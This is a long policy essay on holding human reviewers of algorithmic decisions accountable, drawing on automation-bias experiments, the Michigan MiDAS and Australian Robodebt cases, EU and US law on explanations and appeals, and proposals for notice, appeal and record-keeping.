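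Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) added accountability to this kind of task in *Accountability and Automation Bias*. Some students expected to explain their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Others expected to answer for a different part of the job, such as how well they kept the target centred, or for nothing. The first group made fewer errors of both kinds than the others. Most caseworkers already answer to someone for something, but if that is the number of cases they close, the experiment gives no reason to expect them to check flags more carefully.

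Accountability seems to help most when the decision aid is poor. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right 60% of the time for some and 80% for others. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who had to answer for their performance. The sample was small for four conditions, and the result needs repeating.

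Professionals may respond less to being told that they are accountable. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested practising pilots in airline-type cockpit scenarios. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference, but those who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. Perhaps the pilots already answered to so many people that one more did not affect them. Careful pilots may also be more inclined to describe themselves as accountable, so feeling accountable may not have made them careful. Either way, an agency can't assume that announcing a new accountability forum will change how experienced staff work.

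Being answerable did affect the regulators in *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, who judged a case with conflicting and incomplete information. That task is closer to reviewing a benefits file than a flight simulator is. Those who expected to justify themselves took longer, recalled the facts more accurately and no longer gave undue weight to whatever they had read last. Regulators were also more accurate than students given the same task. However, no software advised them, and the gains were in how they handled the material. Better recall should lead to better decisions but does not guarantee them.

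There is little evidence on how accountability affects people who work with automated systems. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, could find only two published studies. He then ran his own with 40 people who played a game alongside an automated partner. He told half of them that he would interview them afterwards, and the other half that he was not collecting data. The groups differed on three of eleven measures: how many resources they shared, their own score and the automated partner's score. They did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their choices, so it is hard to attribute the other differences to accountability. Wilkins calls the results inconclusive. He adds that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, since most experiments are short. This matters for caseworkers, who review flags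 for years.

### Which kind of accountability helps

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the psychological research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder. Accountability works best when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they do not know. The audience should also care about accuracy, be more interested in how people reached a judgement than in the judgement itself, know the subject reasonably well and have a legitimate reason to ask.

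Each of these conditions removes an easier way to satisfy the audience. If people know the audience's opinion, they can adopt it. Tetlock found in 1983 that people who expected to defend a position to someone else sometimes shifted their view and sometimes thought about it in a more complex way. When people do not know what the other person believes, they have little choice but to work out the likely objections. People who hear about the audience only after they have decided tend to look for reasons why they were right, which can make them hold more firmly to a bad decision.

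Most caseworkers know what their supervisor wants. Suppose a minister has promised parliament that fraud will fall, and the team's monthly report shows how much money it has recovered. A caseworker who has to explain each decision to that supervisor has a strong incentive to accept a doubtful fraud flag from the software. More supervision of this kind would increase the pressure to accept flags. Answering to a panel of claimants known to oppose the software would create the opposite pressure, and caseworkers might clear fraudulent claims to avoid an argument.

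Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that accountability can distort judgement. *Do the Right Thing* reports a simulated meeting about advertising copy with staff from real advertising agencies. Accountability sometimes led them to stress information acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Hall (2015) collects other harmful effects from earlier studies, including more age stereotyping, flawed performance evaluations and wasted resources, and notes that accountability can amplify biases as well as reduce them.

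Accountability may also make reviewers defer more to software. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, raise the possibility that managers who answer to a third party choose their advice according to what they expect that party to value. A caseworker might similarly expect "the score was 91" to be easier to defend in a meeting than "the mother's explanation seemed honest to me", and so defer to the score. A forum can prevent this by refusing to accept the score as a reason.

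### Recent experiments with AI advice

Ordinary automation shows people a warning light or a score that they have to notice. A chatbot gives them a finished answer, and recent experiments suggest that this changes their behaviour in a different way. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could decline to answer when they were unsure. With access to AI advice, they almost never did, although the advice was usually wrong. Without a reward for accuracy, people with the AI became far more confident and far less accurate. This is unusual, because people typically move only about a third of the way towards another person's advice.

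When participants were rewarded for accuracy, they sought the AI's advice less, overrode it more often, declined to answer somewhat more and got more answers right, but the AI still made them less likely to say "I don't know". Paying for correct answers isn't accountability, since nobody asks for an explanation, but the result does show that people can be more careful with AI advice when they have something at stake. It also suggests that reviewers need a way to act on their uncertainty, which agencies tend to neglect. A caseworker who is unsure about a flag should be able to ask for a document or pass the file to a colleague, and a screen that offers only "accept" and "override" allows neither.

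A caseworker's stake in a decision depends partly on whom others will blame for it. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), observers judged people who had acted selfishly or generously after taking advice. When someone followed selfish advice, observers placed slightly more responsibility on a human adviser than on an AI, with average scores of 37.8 and 35.7. The gap was 2.6 points when the advice was generous. Observers did not punish the decision-maker any less for following a human than for following an AI. The differences are tiny, and judgements about selfishness are far removed from a benefits office. Still, the results give little support to officials who expect the public to be lenient because software recommended the decision.

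Careful habits may also wear off. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his research on people who work with AI over repeated tasks. Over time, people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers, and those who did missed even obvious errors when the systems later went wrong. He recommends testing whether staff can still spot failures after repeated exposure. By the same reasoning, if caseworkers meet a forum only once, during training, months of mostly correct answers from the software could undo the effect of being answerable to it.

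### Advice that fits a stereotype

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested for a more selective deference to software than the general kind discussed so far. They suspected that officials follow advice more readily when it matches what they already believe about a group, and called this selective adherence.

In three survey experiments in the Netherlands, participants decided whether to renew teachers' contracts. Each participant saw a prediction about the teachers, from either an algorithm or a human expert, and other evidence that contradicted it. In the first study, with 605 people, participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. The second study, with 904 people, had the same result and also varied whether the prediction counted against a teacher from an ethnic minority. Participants were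 more likely to follow the prediction when it fitted the stereotype, to the same degree for the algorithm and the expert.

The pattern did not appear in the third study, of 1,345 civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and think the publicity had made officials more alert to discrimination. The tax authorities' risk model had treated foreign nationality as a sign of possible fraud, and parents lost their benefits and had to repay large sums. According to Amnesty International, the officials who checked the flagged files by hand had no information about why the model had flagged them.

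If the researchers' explanation is correct, public disgrace changed how thousands of officials judged individual cases, at least for a while. But civil servants may also differ from the general public in training, and officials who had just watched a government fall over discrimination would know which answer looked good in a survey. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. It is safest to conclude that selective adherence happens among ordinary people and may happen among officials, including in offices such as Allegheny County's, where staff have overridden many erroneous scores.

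Accountability will not catch this bias if the forum looks only at totals. Suppose that half of 1,000 fraud flags are on claimants with foreign-sounding names, and caseworkers override 50 flags. The override rate is 5% whether they cleared 25 people in each group or 40 in one and 10 in the other. An uneven split might not be due to bias, because the software may make more mistakes about one group. The forum would have to compare files that are alike in everything but the claimant's background, and ask the caseworker to explain why one payment stopped and another did not.

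### Officials who answer to a public

Real communities have interests, unlike the strangers who ask for reasons in laboratory studies. The best evidence on how officials respond to such communities comes from elected judges in the United States, who are in effect case reviewers whom the public can vote out.

In *Accountability and Coercion*, Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon (2004) examined 22,095 criminal cases in Pennsylvania in the 1990s. Judges there keep their seats by winning a yes-or-no vote at fixed intervals. Sentences became harsher as a judge's vote approached, and Huber and Gordon attribute at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of prison time to this effect. In *Crime, Punishment, and Politics*, Carlos Berdejó and Noam Yuchtman (2013) found the same cycle among judges in Washington State. Sentences for serious crimes were about 10% longer at the end of a judge's electoral cycle than at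 the beginning, and judges went above the range in the sentencing guidelines 50% more often.

A 10% difference adds six months to a five-year sentence. Two people convicted of the same offence should not serve different terms because one appeared in court closer to the judge's next election, though someone who thinks judges are generally too lenient might welcome the longer sentences as voters getting their way. Huber and Gordon attribute the pattern to what voters can see. Most voters know little about a judge's work, so a single publicised case can settle their opinion, and they are more likely to notice a sentence that was too short than one that was too long. Judges who want to stay in office therefore have reason to err on the harsh side.

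Child welfare screeners face a similar imbalance. The death of a child whose report they closed may be on the news for weeks, while a needless investigation of a family rarely makes the local paper. A screener who fears such publicity will tend to accept high scores and override low ones. But screeners are not elected and work out of public view, so the pressure on them is probably weaker than on an elected official and probably comes through their managers.

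Elections are a blunt way of answering to a community. Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson tested something closer to what advocates of community oversight want in 50 rural Ugandan communities, each with its own public clinic (*Power to the People*, 2009). In half of them, local organisations gave residents a report card on the clinic's performance, then held meetings where residents and staff agreed on what should improve and how residents would monitor it. Residents had no power to dismiss anyone, but a year later use of outpatient services was about 20% higher in these communities than in the others, and deaths of children under five were about a third lower.

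Pia Raffler, Daniel Posner and Doug Parkerson modelled a later trial closely on that design, with 376 health centres and more than 14,000 households. They found modest improvements in the quality of treatment and in patients' satisfaction, but no effect on clinic use or child deaths. They found no evidence that the improvements in treatment came from residents' monitoring, or that any one of the programme's main parts worked better.

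The second trial deserves more weight because it had more than seven times as many clinics, which makes its result less subject to chance. Both results could be right if Ugandan clinics improved in the decade between the trials, leaving residents less to fix. Even so, anyone proposing community oversight of caseworkers should expect a result closer to the modest one. Giving people information and a meeting does not reliably lead them to pressure officials, or lead officials to change what they do.

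Caseworkers' failings are also harder to see than a clinic's. Villagers can see whether a clinic is open, the nurse has turned up and the medicine has run out. Nobody outside the office can see a caseworker accept a flag without opening the file, and a claimant who receives a refusal letter can't tell whether the decision was made carefully. Residents return to the same clinic, whereas a claimant may never learn the caseworker's name. A forum for case reviewers would first need access to files and records of how reviewers handled them, or it would have less information than the Ugandan villagers did.

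In the laboratory experiments, accountability most often made people take longer over a decision, which a caseworker with six minutes a file cannot do. Under that caseload, the easiest way to prepare for questions is to write better reasons for decisions the software has already made.

### Process, timing and audience

An agency that wants accountability to improve decisions has to decide what reviewers answer for, when to tell them and who will question them.

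Holding individual reviewers to the outcome of each case punishes reasonable decisions. Suppose a screener closes 500 reports, each with a one-in-100 chance that the child later comes to serious harm. Even if she judges every report correctly, about five of the children will still be seriously harmed. A forum that examines only those five cases will see only failures. The screener can protect herself by referring all 500 reports for investigation, but about 495 families would then be investigated unnecessarily.

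Questions about process avoid this problem. Did the reviewer read the whole file, what did she find that the score did not reflect, and what would have changed her mind? A forum that asks these questions about cases drawn at random, before anyone knows how they turned out, will see good decisions as well as bad ones. The weakness of process accountability is that reviewers learn to produce the paperwork, so the forum has to probe their reasons instead of checking that a reason exists. Outcomes are better evidence about a whole system, because 500 cases can show whether harm is more common than the scores predicted. The people who chose the software and the threshold should answer for those outcomes.

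Before reviewers make a decision, they should know that they may have to explain it, but the questions can come afterwards. An agency could tell staff that a panel will read one in every 50 closed files, chosen at random. If a caseworker accepted 20 flags a month without reading them, the panel would have about a one-in-three chance of drawing at least one of those files in a given month, and about a 91% chance over six months. The experiments do not establish how high the odds must be before behaviour changes, but they suggest that calling a caseworker in after a scandal, with no earlier warning, will mostly lead them to defend what they did.

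Asking a panel for its opinion while a case is still open may bring in facts that the caseworker lacked, which is a good reason to do it, but it also tells the caseworker what answer the panel would like. If the panel is to judge the caseworker's reasoning later, it should supply facts while the case is open but withhold its conclusion.

The choice of audience is the hardest of the three. The voting majority sees mainly one kind of error, as the judges' sentences show, and may misjudge the people affected, as non-claimants misjudged claimants in Dong and colleagues' surveys. The people a system decides about know more about its mistakes and suffer most from wrongful flags. But a caseworker can easily guess their preferences, and Lerner and Tetlock's review gives reason to expect officials to flatter an audience whose preferences they can guess. A panel whose members have different things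 to lose would be harder to please in advance. For child welfare, it might include a parent who went through a needless investigation and an adult whom the authorities failed to protect as a child. A caseworker who didn't know which one would ask the first question would have to prepare for both.

Such a panel may not need the power to punish. Schillemans and Aleksovska studied accountability without penalties in an experiment with administrative leaders in Denmark, who reacted to descriptions of bodies holding them to account that varied in several ways. A mixture of external incentives and the leaders' relationship with the body best explained their decisions. These were senior officials responding to hypothetical situations, and frontline staff may care less about a panel they seldom meet. If the relationship matters to caseworkers too, a panel should meet the same ones often enough for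 them to care about its opinion.

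## Notice, reasons and appeal

Even a panel that reads one closed file in every 50 will miss most of the families whose payments stopped by mistake. Each of those families needs someone to look again at its own file, usually through an appeal. For an appeal to work, the person has to learn of the decision, learn that software played a part in it, and receive reasons. A second reviewer needs the power to undo the decision, and the payment or visa status should continue during the appeal. Most people also need help from someone who knows the rules. The first reviewer has to be told the result.

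A failure early in the process hides later ones. If an agency never reaches the people it accuses, it will receive few appeals, and its managers may take that as a sign that the decisions were right.

### Notice

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find benefit fraud. Former claimants sued, and in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) the Michigan Supreme Court accepted their allegations as true for that stage of the case. The claimants alleged that the agency sent questionnaires to suspects through their online accounts, with no letter or email to alert them, and that many people never saw the questions.

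In July 2014 the agency ruled that Teddy Broe had been ineligible for benefits he claimed in 2013, and demanded more than $8,000, including penalties and interest. Broe no longer used the online account because he no longer received benefits. He wrote to contest the decision in April 2015, and in May the agency seized his tax refunds. It first rejected his appeal as too late, then reconsidered, decided in his favour in November and returned the money.

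*Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (OPEN MINDS, 2017) reports the state auditor's finding that Michigan's unemployment agency had not properly notified people accused of fraud in 2014, so they could not appeal in time. The agency later rechecked the cases itself, and its parent body, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, announced the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Appeals had settled only 4,955 cases. In another 62,784, people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed, so about 7% of the penalties had reached an appeal reviewer.

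| Who made the fraud finding | Cases nobody appealed | Share reversed in the recheck | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

These reversals total about 44,100, or 70% of the penalties that people had not challenged. The agency began refunding more than $20.8 million.

Accounts of MiDAS often give a higher error rate. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93% of fraud findings were wrong, but that figure covered only an early review of some of the cases. The 2017 figures are better because they cover every unappealed case. The agency said, however, that in most of the reversed cases the person had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud. It was reviewing its own decisions and had reason to prefer that account. Still, many of these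 people may have owed something, and the agency's mistake was to call them fraudsters and add penalties.

The investigators' 44% is high for a human check, though far lower than the software's 85%. The two groups of cases may have differed from the start, so the gap doesn't measure how much the investigators helped.

An outsider can often tell from dates when notice has failed. If most people first contact the agency after it has taken money from them, its earlier messages did not reach them. A large share of appeals rejected as late is another sign. Broe would have had a fair chance if the agency had sent a notice by post as well as online, saying that software had flagged the claim and giving the deadline to appeal.

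### Reasons

The Michigan claimants also alleged that the questionnaires did not explain what the agency suspected. Someone in that position knows there is an accusation but can only guess which document would rebut it. They need explanations of what the software did and what the human reviewer did, and European law is much clearer about the software.

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation for the data it holds on them. If it made a decision about them automatically, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found her a poor risk. The credit firm told her little more than that it had given certain data about her equal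 weight, and it showed her a score suggesting that her credit was very good.

An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the firm owed CK a proper explanation. The firm gave her no further information, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused to act. CK went back to court, where an expert listed what she needed: the data used, the formula, the value she received on each factor, and the ranges within which different people got the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a year's worth of other scores from the same calculation, so she could check whether the explanation was true.

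The Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the organisation actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, because most people could not follow them. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. It reasoned that people can't use their right to contest an automated decision without understanding why the decision went against them.

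An agency might tell a benefit claimant, "The system would not have flagged your claim if your employer and your tenancy agreement had shown the same address." The claimant then knows to send proof of a recent move. But the agency could usually name several changes that would have altered the result, and might choose one that is true but useless, such as a different age. A claimants' representative should therefore ask the agency to name changes involving facts that the claimant could prove or correct.

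Agencies and their suppliers may object that the explanation would reveal a trade secret. Under the ruling, a firm making this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally let trade secrets defeat access requests, and the court held that EU law does not allow such a rule. The same procedure would suit agencies that fear that an explanation would help fraudsters. The Australian applicant who never learned how software had calculated a rental subsidy would have had a much stronger case under this approach.

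The ruling has two limits for people who deal with public agencies. First, it covers only decisions made solely by automated means, and an agency can deny that a decision was solely automated by pointing to the official who signed it. The *SCHUFA* ruling on credit scores makes this harder, but only where whoever receives the score "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. Second, Article 22 of the GDPR spells out a right to human intervention only for automated decisions based on a contract or on consent. When a statute authorises the decision, as it usually does for public agencies, the article leaves it to that statute to provide suitable safeguards.

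Article 86 of the EU AI Act is better suited to decisions involving human reviewers, because it still applies when a person signs off. It covers decisions that an organisation makes using the output of one of the high-risk systems listed in the Act. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. But claimants should not count on Article 86 yet, because the Act's main high-risk rules have been delayed.

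Neither provision expressly requires reviewers to state what they checked, but an agency can. In a useful letter, the caseworker would name the documents they read, explain why those documents did not resolve the flag, and tell the claimant what would. "Your evidence was insufficient" does none of this. Claimants' groups can test an agency by collecting 50 refusal letters, removing the names, and trying to match the letters to the case files. If nobody can, the letters do not contain reasons.

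### A second reviewer who can reverse

Grant Bauserman, the first plaintiff in the Michigan case, was told by the agency in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested on time through its website. The agency forwarded his protest to the state's hearing office, which sent it back. The agency therefore reviewed its own decision, and eventually decided in his favour.

An appeal is useful only if a different reviewer decides it, has the original documents and can replace the first decision with their own. It also helps if that reviewer forms a view before reading the first reviewer's conclusion. A reviewer who can only send the case back, or who only checks that the first reviewer followed the procedure, is much less useful to the claimant.

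Medicare Advantage, the privately insured part of the US public health programme for older and disabled people, offers some evidence on whether an outside reviewer matters. Many treatments need the insurer's approval in advance, and if an insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. There is no such automatic review in Medicaid managed care, which covers people with low incomes, or in the insurance marketplaces set up under the Affordable Care Act. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, compared the largest insurers in each programme. In 2025, these insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid and 43% in the marketplaces.

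A federal inspector general has suggested that automatic review could explain the difference, because insurers check a denial more carefully when an outsider will see it next. This is plausible and would be consistent with the laboratory finding that people take more care when they expect to be questioned. But the three programmes cover different patients and treatments, so other explanations are possible.

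In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave federal agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for high-impact AI. Agencies must ensure human oversight, offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate, and seek feedback from users and the public. The words "where appropriate" give agencies considerable discretion, and senior officials can waive the practices. The memorandum applies to federal agencies, so it would not have helped anyone accused by Michigan's state system, and individuals cannot normally sue to enforce it.

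Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before the original took effect. The new law drops the duties to run risk programmes and impact assessments but keeps notice, disclosure, record-keeping and human review or reconsideration (Proskauer, *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite*). It applies when an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). That wording is wider than the GDPR's "solely", since it can cover decisions that a person makes using a score. An adverse outcome includes one that materially reduces someone's access to an opportunity or service (Skadden, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, 2026).

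Nobody can use the new Colorado right yet. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 if the state's attorney general has finished writing the rules by then. The AI company xAI is challenging the law, and a court has paused enforcement until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction, LawFuel reported in June. Federal efforts to override state AI laws could end the law too. A benefit claimant would also have to show that a law written to protect "consumers" binds the agency that refused them.

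An agency's reversal rate alone cannot show whether its appeal reviewers do their job. A rate near zero may mean that the first decisions were good or that the second reviewer upholds everything. Among the six Medicare Advantage insurers in KFF's analysis, Centene overturned more than 90% of appealed denials and Kaiser Permanente 40%, but the data do not include the reasons for either rate. To judge the reviewers, someone outside the agency has to read a sample of the decisions they upheld.

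### Payment while the appeal runs

In June 2015, the Michigan agency took Bauserman's tax refund while his protest was still unanswered. It declared its original decisions "null and void" at the end of September and gave the money back. For about ten months he had faced a debt of nearly $20,000 that he did not owe.

Workers who had claimed unemployment benefits during the pandemic said that the agency did something similar after MiDAS, ordering them to repay before it had resolved their protests or appeals. A second class action followed. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Court gives preliminary approval to pandemic-era class action settlement* (2024) describes a proposed $55 million fund. The preliminary settlement covered more than 23,000 people, with an average payment of just over $1,400, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *New date set for final hearing in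 pandemic-era class action against UIA* (2025).

The argument against continuing payments during an appeal is that some people will lose, and others will appeal just to delay. Suppose a family receives $300 a week and an appeal takes ten weeks. If the agency keeps paying and wins, it has to recover $3,000 from a family that may not have it. If it stops paying and loses, the family has gone ten weeks without the money and may have lost its home, which a later back payment won't restore. Unlike the family, the agency can spread its losses across thousands of cases.

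Continued payment can still leave a claimant in debt, and someone who fears owing $3,000 may not appeal, even with a good case. Agencies can reduce that fear by limiting what they recover from people who appealed honestly, and by deciding appeals faster. Speed matters most for visa applicants abroad, who have no status to keep while they wait.

For every appeal, someone can easily check the dates in the records to see whether the agency stopped or took money before the appeal ended.

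### Help from an advocate

Most people who could appeal do not. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) used data from all the programme's insurers. Those insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials (about 470,000), and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those (about 380,000). Some 3.6 million denials went unchallenged. KFF's newer figures for 2025 cover only the six largest insurers and don't include the number of appeals, so they don't show whether more people now appeal.

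Some insurers use AI to review requests, but the figures cover appeals in general and do not separate out decisions that involved AI. They also do not show that 80% of the unchallenged denials were wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

Appealing takes time and knowledge that people may lack when they are ill or out of work. The Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026), which campaigns for patients, cites the head of a nursing home chain, who said he had helped residents appeal up to 12 times to continue their stays and had won every time. He has a financial interest in longer stays, but his residents had help from someone who knew the procedure and would keep appealing, which most patients lack.

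Advocates also supply missing documents, the most common innocent explanation for a wrong refusal. KFF notes that successful appeals may reflect requests that lacked the right paperwork, and the Michigan agency said that hearings often brought out facts it had not had. This does not excuse the first reviewer. A caseworker who could see that a document was missing could have asked for it, and a forum should ask why they did not.

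An advocate needs to be independent of the agency, see the whole file and, with the person's consent, be allowed to appeal for them. Agencies can compare how often appeals succeed with and without an advocate. Some gap is normal because advocates choose stronger cases. If the gap persists among similar cases, the appeal reviewers are relying on advocates to find facts that the reviewers should find themselves.

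### Telling the first reviewer

An appeal can correct a claimant's case without the caseworker who made the mistake ever learning of it. A caseworker who accepts 20 fraud flags a month accepts 240 a year, and at Michigan's rate about 17 of those would reach an appeal. If 12 succeeded and the caseworker heard why each time, they would learn where the software goes wrong about once a month, on average. If nobody reported the results, the caseworker would see no complaints about any of the 240 flags.

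The report should give the reason for the reversal, because a reversal based on a new payslip calls for a different response from one based on a payslip already in the file. The report should also go to whoever sets the software's rules, or the next caseworker will receive the same bad flag. If the nursing home executive's account is right, the insurers kept losing on the same question and issuing the same denial. Either the results never reached the people who made the first decisions, or those people had no reason to change.

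If managers count reversals against caseworkers, caseworkers have a reason to write letters that discourage appeals and to resist admitting errors that claimants find. A caseworker who misread one file needs to know about the mistake. Discipline makes sense for someone who keeps ignoring documents after several reports of the problem.

### Why appeals did not stop Robodebt

Australia had a working appeal route when it introduced the scheme now known as Robodebt, and people used it successfully, but the scheme continued for years. It was meant to recover overpayments from people who had received welfare since 2010–11, and it relied on income averaging. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported while on benefits, the software treated the difference as undeclared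 income.

Suppose a student receives benefits from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and correctly reports no income. In January the student starts work and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, A$26,000 in all. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight of the year, so the student appears to have failed to report A$13,000 while on benefits. An expert who advised the later inquiry explained in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, that the method assumes steady earnings, which many people on benefits do not have.

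Staff had previously checked such mismatches, for example by asking employers when they had paid the person. The scheme removed that check and left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with years-old payslips. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* in Mortgage Business. The government later put the number of victims at more than 500,000.

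Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reported that one department received legal advice in November 2014, before the Robodebt scheme began, that income averaging "did not accord with legislation". It also reported that there is no evidence this department passed the advice on to the department designing the scheme. Once the debts began, people appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Numerous first-tier decisions rejected income averaging, but the scheme continued, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

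Each of those decisions cancelled or reduced only one person's debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so later claimants' lawyers could not cite them, and the department could accept each loss and keep sending letters. That changed only after Victoria Legal Aid brought a Federal Court case for Deanna Amato. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was not lawful, and the same month it stopped relying on averaging alone.

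Royal commissions are Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry. In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported that the scheme's calculations were neither accurate nor lawful. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a description the Prime Minister of Australia repeated in a statement titled *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commissioner heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

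The Federal Court did not approve a class action settlement until 2021, and the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation only in September 2025. The commissioner referred some individuals to other bodies for possible action but put their names in a sealed chapter. People who had received the letters could read how the scheme came about but could not learn which officials might face consequences for it.

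### Finding the pattern

The tribunal members who cancelled Robodebt debts could see the faulty calculation in each file, but many patterns don't show up in a single file. Suppose software wrongly flags 60 of every 1,000 claimants in one group and 30 of every 1,000 in another. If a tenth of those wrongly flagged appeal, reviewers receive six cases from the first group and three from the second, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. If people in the first group are half as likely to appeal as people in the second, reviewers receive three cases from each, and the software appears to treat the groups alike. Appeal reviewers don't see the people who didn't appeal or the claims the software didn't flag.

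Someone has to combine individual cases to reveal a pattern. In Medicare Advantage, a Senate inquiry and reports by the federal inspector general found that the largest insurers denied care after a hospital stay, such as a nursing home place, far more often than other care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* notes that insurers do not yet have to report denials by type of service, so the public data could not have shown this difference. There are three other ways to pool cases, and each gives affected people something a single appeal does not.

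A group complaint is the cheapest option. A legal centre or claimants' association that sees the same error in ten files can present them together and ask the agency to search for other cases. The group knows which error to look for, and no claimant has to disclose their finances alone. But the agency may be free to ignore the complaint.

An ombudsman can demand records that a claimants' group can't get, and can examine cases that nobody appealed. But having an ombudsman doesn't guarantee accountability. The Robodebt Royal Commission criticised both the Commonwealth Ombudsman's Office and the information commissioner's office, according to the law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023). An ombudsman who accepts an agency's assurance that a calculation is sound gives it credibility it would not otherwise have.

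A class action can win compensation and a ruling that binds the agency. Bauserman's case established, by four votes to three, that people can claim damages from the state of Michigan for breaches of their constitutional rights when no other adequate remedy exists. Two of the three dissenting judges thought that only the legislature could create such a claim, and the third would have refused damages in this case under an earlier test. The state then agreed to pay $20 million, and the Court of Claims gave final approval in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024).

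Class actions are slow and leave people out. After nearly nine years of litigation, more than 3,000 people were expected to receive a share of the settlement, Bridge Michigan reported, although the agency had reversed some 44,000 unappealed findings. Only people whose money the agency first took on or after 9 March 2015 could join, Legal News explained, because Michigan sets a short deadline for claims against the state. People who lost money earlier could have missed the deadline before they knew others had the same complaint. Because the case was settled, no investigator had to explain at a trial why they had accepted a particular flag.

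Agencies could act on a pattern of reversals much sooner if their rules required it. One rule might be that after five reversals on the same ground, the agency stops using that ground and searches its closed files for similar cases. Robodebt would have reached that threshold early, given how many tribunal decisions rejected income averaging. The threshold should be low enough for the few people who appeal to reach it, which may mean two reversals for a small programme.

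A right to appeal does not help people whom a system passes over, because they receive no decision to contest. In child welfare, a neighbour or teacher who reported a concern may have the best reason to object, but cannot use an appeal route built for claimants. Agencies could let people who make reports ask for a second look, within limits that protect the family's privacy.

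## What to record and publish about reviewers' decisions

Michigan learned how often its investigators had wrongly confirmed fraud findings only because it reopened every case that nobody had appealed. An agency could learn this every year, far more cheaply, by recording what its case reviewers do and having someone re-examine a random sample of their files. Claimants' groups could then question the agency without waiting for a scandal. But the files describe people's income, health and family life, so the agency has to record more than it publishes.

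### What to record

For every flagged case, an agency needs six records.

| Record | What it lets a forum find out |
|---|---|
| The output, as the reviewer saw it | Whether the reviewer had a score, a label or a summary, and which version of the software produced it |
| The decision | Whether the reviewer accepted the flag, overrode it, asked for a document or passed the file on |
| The reason | What in the file supported the decision, whichever way it went |
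| The time spent | Whether anyone could have read the file in that time |
| The appeal result | Whether the person appealed, what happened and why |
| The person's group | Whether errors fall more heavily on some people, by nationality, sex or disability for example |

The agency has to save the AI's output when the reviewer sees it, because the agency may not be able to recreate that output later. In her study of parliamentary questions, Yorke ran one version of her GPT-4o classifier five times with the same settings, and 5.4% of the questions changed label at least once. She also lost the raw outputs of an earlier experiment when someone deleted the cloud storage that held them. An agency that lost its records this way could not tell a claimant what the caseworker had seen.

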